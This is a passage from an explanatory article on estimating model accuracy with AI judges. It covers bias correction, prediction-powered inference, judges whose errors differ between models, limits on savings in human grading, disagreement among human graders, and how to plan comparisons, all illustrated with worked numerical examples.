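where n is the number of proofs judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of flawed and sound proofs that people have graded. (Their full method also makes small adjustments for sample size.) Suppose the judge in the example graded 1,000 proofs, and its error rates come from 100 flawed and 100 sound ones. The three terms in the numerator are 0.00025, 0.00052 and 0.00017. Dividing their sum by 0.7² gives a variance of 0.0019, so the standard error is 4.4 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 51%.

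Without the correction, a report would give 50% with an interval of 47% to 53%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 43%. Running the judge on more proofs wouldn't reduce the corrected estimate's margin of error much, because that shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited proofs, the margin would be about 7 points either way.

The mix of flawed and sound proofs that people grade also affects the width of the interval. If only 10% of the work being judged is sound, most of the uncertainty comes from the false acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues' rule would then divide 200 human grades into about 159 flawed proofs and 41 sound ones, which makes the interval roughly a fifth narrower than an even split would. Following the rule requires some control over how many proofs of each kind are graded, for example by choosing from proofs that people have already graded.

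The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a J close to 0 turns small errors in the measured rates into large errors in the estimate.

The correction can even be worse than ignoring the judge. If people had graded 200 random proofs from the 1,000, their pass rate would have had a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with nearly 9 for the corrected score. Lee and colleagues calculated that if half the work is sound and the judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed items, the correction does better only when the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. They tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. None passed the threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval,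 GPT-4.1-mini did pass.

The correction would save much more work if a developer could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every later model. But reusing the rates assumes the judge makes mistakes equally often on every model's work.

### When the errors differ between models

Suppose two models each write sound proofs 40% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the sound proofs from both. It also accepts 20% of the first model's flawed proofs and 30% of the second's. The first model scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%, and the second scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%. The second appears to lead by 6 points even though the two are equally good, and judging more proofs would only make this false lead look more certain.

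Correcting both scores with the average false acceptance rate, 25%, widens the 6-point gap between them, because the correction divides the gap by a J of 0.65. The estimates become 35% and 45%. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model gives 40% for both.

A judge could make such unequal errors if it shared one model's blind spots, or if one model's mistakes were harder to find. Averaging over many proofs removes random errors, which is why Luong and colleagues' judge could rank models well even though its single grades were unreliable. But averaging does not remove a consistent difference in how lenient the judge is towards each model.

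*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correcting a judge's scores can make a wrong comparison worse. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But before correction, Gemma 3 scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge, and 11.5 points lower with Gemma 4 31B. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, such as −63.5 to +52.8 points. The judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4.

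A judge can also reverse a ranking when the models are better than it is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and it is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks A wrong only on the 10 questions that A got right and the judge got wrong, and it marks B wrong on 15 for the same reason. A therefore scores 90% and B scores 85%, although their true scores are 90% and 95%.

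A judge that usually agrees with people can still score models inaccurately. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the correct verdict in a fraction r of cases can score a model up to 1 − r too high or too low. At 85% agreement, the raw scores guarantee the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. That is the worst case, but developers often compare models that differ by only a few points.

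### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses human grades to measure how far the judge's average is off for one particular model. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge passes 54% of 1,000 proofs by a model, and people and the judge both grade 100 other proofs by the same model:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
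| People pass | 41 | 2 | 43 |
| People fail | 14 | 43 | 57 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

On these 100 proofs, the judge's pass rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from its 54% pass rate on the other 1,000 proofs gives an estimate of 42%.

The human grades alone would give 43%, so the judge hardly changes the estimate here. It does make it more precise. With human grades alone, the variance is 0.43 × 0.57/100 = 0.00245. With prediction-powered inference, it has two parts:

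- The judge's pass rate on the 1,000 proofs contributes 0.54 × 0.46/1,000 = 0.00025.
- The difference between the judge and people is 1 on 14 proofs, −1 on 2 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and dividing by 100 gives 0.00146.

The total variance is 0.00170. Since 0.00245/0.00170 is about 1.44, the 100 human grades now give an estimate as precise as about 144 would without the judge. The margin of error falls from 9.7 points to 8.1.

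A refined version, often called PPI++, averages the estimate above with the pass rate from the human grades, using the weight that minimizes variance. In this example, the judge-based estimate gets a weight of 0.64, the result is 42.4%, and the 100 human grades give about the precision that 182 would give without the judge. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human grades, the weight would be zero and the method would use the human grades alone. A weak judge therefore does little harm to this estimate, but it makes Rogan and Gladen's correction unstable.

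Rogan and Gladen's correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the graded proofs and the new ones, though the share of sound proofs can differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the graded proofs are a fair sample of the work being scored.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 grades a model's proofs, 40% of which are sound. The judge passes 48% of them. The human grades come from an easier set in which 70% of the proofs are sound, and the judge passes 69% of that set, 1 point too low. Prediction-powered inference would add that point and estimate 49%, 9 points above the true rate. Rogan and Gladen's correction would give (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70 = 40%.

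So if the problems have changed in difficulty but the same model wrote the proofs, the older correction may be better. That correction is risky for a new model, whose errors may be easier or harder for the judge to catch. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ with separate human grades for each model correctly identified Gemma 3 as better but overestimated its lead, estimating it at 14.9 and 13.7 points when it was 4.8. On the maths questions, where the models were almost equal, its estimates were within about a point of the true value.

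A judge's error rates can also vary within one model's work, for example between geometry and algebra. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between groups of outputs.

### How many human grades a judge can save

The number of human grades a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can make each human grade worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) grades, however many proofs it marks. In the example above, ρ² is 0.496, so the 100 human grades could never be worth more than about 198 grades without the judge.

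Their main result is that if a judge is no better than the model it judges, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human grades needed.

The proof assumes that:

- verdicts are pass or fail;
- people grade a random sample of the work;
- the method of estimation is unbiased, and uses only the verdicts and not the content of the questions;
- the judge agrees with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

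The proof uses the last condition to define a judge that is no better than the model. This definition fits best when judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.

A judge can agree with experts on most proofs and still add little to their grades. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, 90 of them sound, and the judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. If all ten disagreements are false acceptances, the judge has passed every proof, and its verdicts carry no information. If five are false acceptances and five are false rejections, adding the judge's verdicts makes each human grade worth at most 1.25 human grades used alone. If all ten are false rejections, the limit is 1.8.

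Developers can save more when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes only half as many. This could happen when a weak model writes the proofs, or when checking is much easier than solving. The actual saving can be well below the limit. In the example with 144 grades, the judge was wrong on 16% of the proofs and the model on 57%, so the limit would be about 7, but the correlation allowed a saving by a factor of less than 2.

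On real data from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, the possible saving also stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but so do the models they judge, and the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model it judges.

### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human grades as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or that some procedure has already settled their disagreements. If the human grades contain errors, the correction builds those errors into the judge's score.

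Suppose 40% of a set of proofs are sound and a perfect judge passes exactly those. Human graders make random mistakes on 10% of the proofs, so they pass 42%. Measured against their grades, the perfect judge appears to reject 14% of the sound proofs and accept 7% of the flawed ones. Correcting the judge's pass rate with these error rates changes it from 40%, which is right, to the graders' 42%. A 10% error rate is realistic, since human graders on the Open Proof Corpus were an estimated 90% accurate. Having two people grade each proof and a third resolve their disagreements would catch many of these mistakes.

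Sometimes people disagree because more than one grade is reasonable, for example when the instructions don't say how many routine steps a proof may leave out. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when evaluators make people choose one rating for such items and then count how often a model judge makes the same choice.

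Suppose 100 proofs include 20 borderline ones, and human graders pass all 20. Judge A grades the 80 clear proofs perfectly but fails the borderline ones. Judge B passes the borderline ones but gets 10 of the clear proofs wrong. B agrees with the graders on 90% of the proofs and A on 80%, so B would score higher on the usual test, even though A made no clear mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 tasks, such as rating toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. Judges chosen by their agreement with single ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the researchers' own method, which allows several ratings for an item. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best ordinary agreement. Mistral Small ranked second to last on that measure but best matched people's decisions about which comments to filter.

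These results rely partly on simulation. The researchers didn't know which ratings people would have considered reasonable, so they tried a range of assumptions. The tasks also didn't include proofs, and a detailed marking scheme may reduce the number of proofs with several defensible grades.

Guerdan and colleagues' simplest recommended remedy is to tell graders how to rate borderline items, or to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. When that isn't possible, graders can mark every rating they consider reasonable. If people have already given single ratings, the evaluator can collect both a single rating and all the reasonable ratings for a small part of the data. In their tests, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having all the reasonable ratings for every item.

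The evaluator could ask separately whether a proof contains a false step and whether it leaves out too much. Agreement between the judge and the graders on false steps is better evidence that the judge can check the reasoning, because agreement on omissions may only show that they follow the same convention about how much detail a proof needs.

### Giving answers to the judge and proofs to people

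To save experts' time, an evaluation can give them only the material that a judge handles badly. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) did this for 63 problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Program matching and GPT-4o, with reference answers, graded the 52 undergraduate problems, 18 of which asked for proofs. Three experts graded every solution to the 11 graduate-level proof problems without knowing which model had written it, and GPT-4o graded these solutions separately for comparison.

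Five models attempted the graduate problems twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of proofs that passed. The experts' figures are averages across the three experts.

| Model | Plain prompt: judge | Plain prompt: experts | Step by step: judge | Step by step: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 21 | 0 | 18 |
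| Mistral Large 3 | 27 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The judge's errors depended on both the model and the prompt. It was too generous to Gemini's proofs with the plain prompt and too harsh on them with the step-by-step prompt, so no single correction could fix both scores. With the step-by-step prompt, the judge ranked Gemini last, while the experts had Gemini tied with Claude for second. Gemini's step-by-step solutions averaged 7,611 words, compared with 310 for GPT-5, and the experts had trouble finding the main argument in them. These differences are rough because, with only 11 problems, one proof changes a judge's result by 9 points.

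The experts agreed with each other somewhat more than with the judge. With the plain prompt, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 between pairs of experts and from 0.48 to 0.51 between the judge and each expert. This supports having people grade the graduate proofs, at least when the alternative is GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The undergraduate results give less support for leaving the rest to the judge. An expert also graded all of those solutions, and agreement with the judge was only moderately better, with kappas between 0.52 and 0.64. Kappa was about 0.6 even on the 21 intermediate problems, which all had fixed answers, so a judge that marks answers against references still needs to be checked against a sample graded by a human.

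### A new judge changes the scale

Scores from two judges, or two versions of one judge, are not directly comparable. In Grayzel's results on 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, people passed 34% of the proofs. The published error rates imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 34%, GPT-OSS-120B 42% and Gemma-4-31B 51%. A developer who switched from DeepSeek to Gemma between two tests would see the pass rate rise by 17 points even if the proofs were the same.

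DeepSeek's total matched the people's only because its roughly 63 false acceptances and 64 false rejections cancelled out.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human grades and still be consistently too high or too low, because correlation ignores a constant shift. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) graded proofs from 0 to 7 by combining three judges, and the combined grades had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades on 90 proofs. The paper used these grades to test a new way of training a small model, which raised the model's average grade from 0.97 to 1.15. That comparison is meaningful because the same judges graded both sets of proofs. If a different judge had graded the second set, a 0.2-point difference between the scales could have produced the whole gain or hidden it.

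Fiedler notes that when the judge changes, an evaluator can measure the new judge's error rates on proofs that people have already graded, with no new human work. To compare a new model with an old one, the evaluator should also have the new judge regrade the old model's proofs. The evaluator should measure the error rates again after changing the judge's prompt or reasoning setting, because Naik and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone could change GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

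### Planning a comparison

An audit large enough to estimate one model's score may be too small to compare two. With 100 human grades for each model and the numbers in the prediction-powered example, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about 11 points. Halving it would take four times as many human grades and judged proofs. If both models attempt the same problems, having people grade both solutions to each sampled problem partly cancels out differences in difficulty, as long as the calculation keeps the pairs together.

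Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before using shared error rates. But a small audit can easily miss a difference that matters. In the example with false acceptance rates of 20% and 30%, grading 100 proofs from each model would yield about 60 flawed ones per model. The 10-point difference would then have a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the audit would usually fail to detect it, even though this difference creates a false lead of 6 points. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 300 flawed proofs from each model.

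Fiedler's maths questions show the same danger. For both judges, the difference in J between the two models could have been zero. Yet correcting the scores with shared error rates made Gemma 3 look 8.9 points worse than Qwen with one judge and 5.7 points worse with the other, when it was really 0.3 points better. When two models are close, it is safer to collect separate human grades for each.

Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, the number of human grades, whether the compared models share them, and which sources of uncertainty the margin covers. When J is low or differs clearly between the models, the report should make a weaker claim rather than switch to whichever correction gives the most favourable result, because switching would hide the problem.
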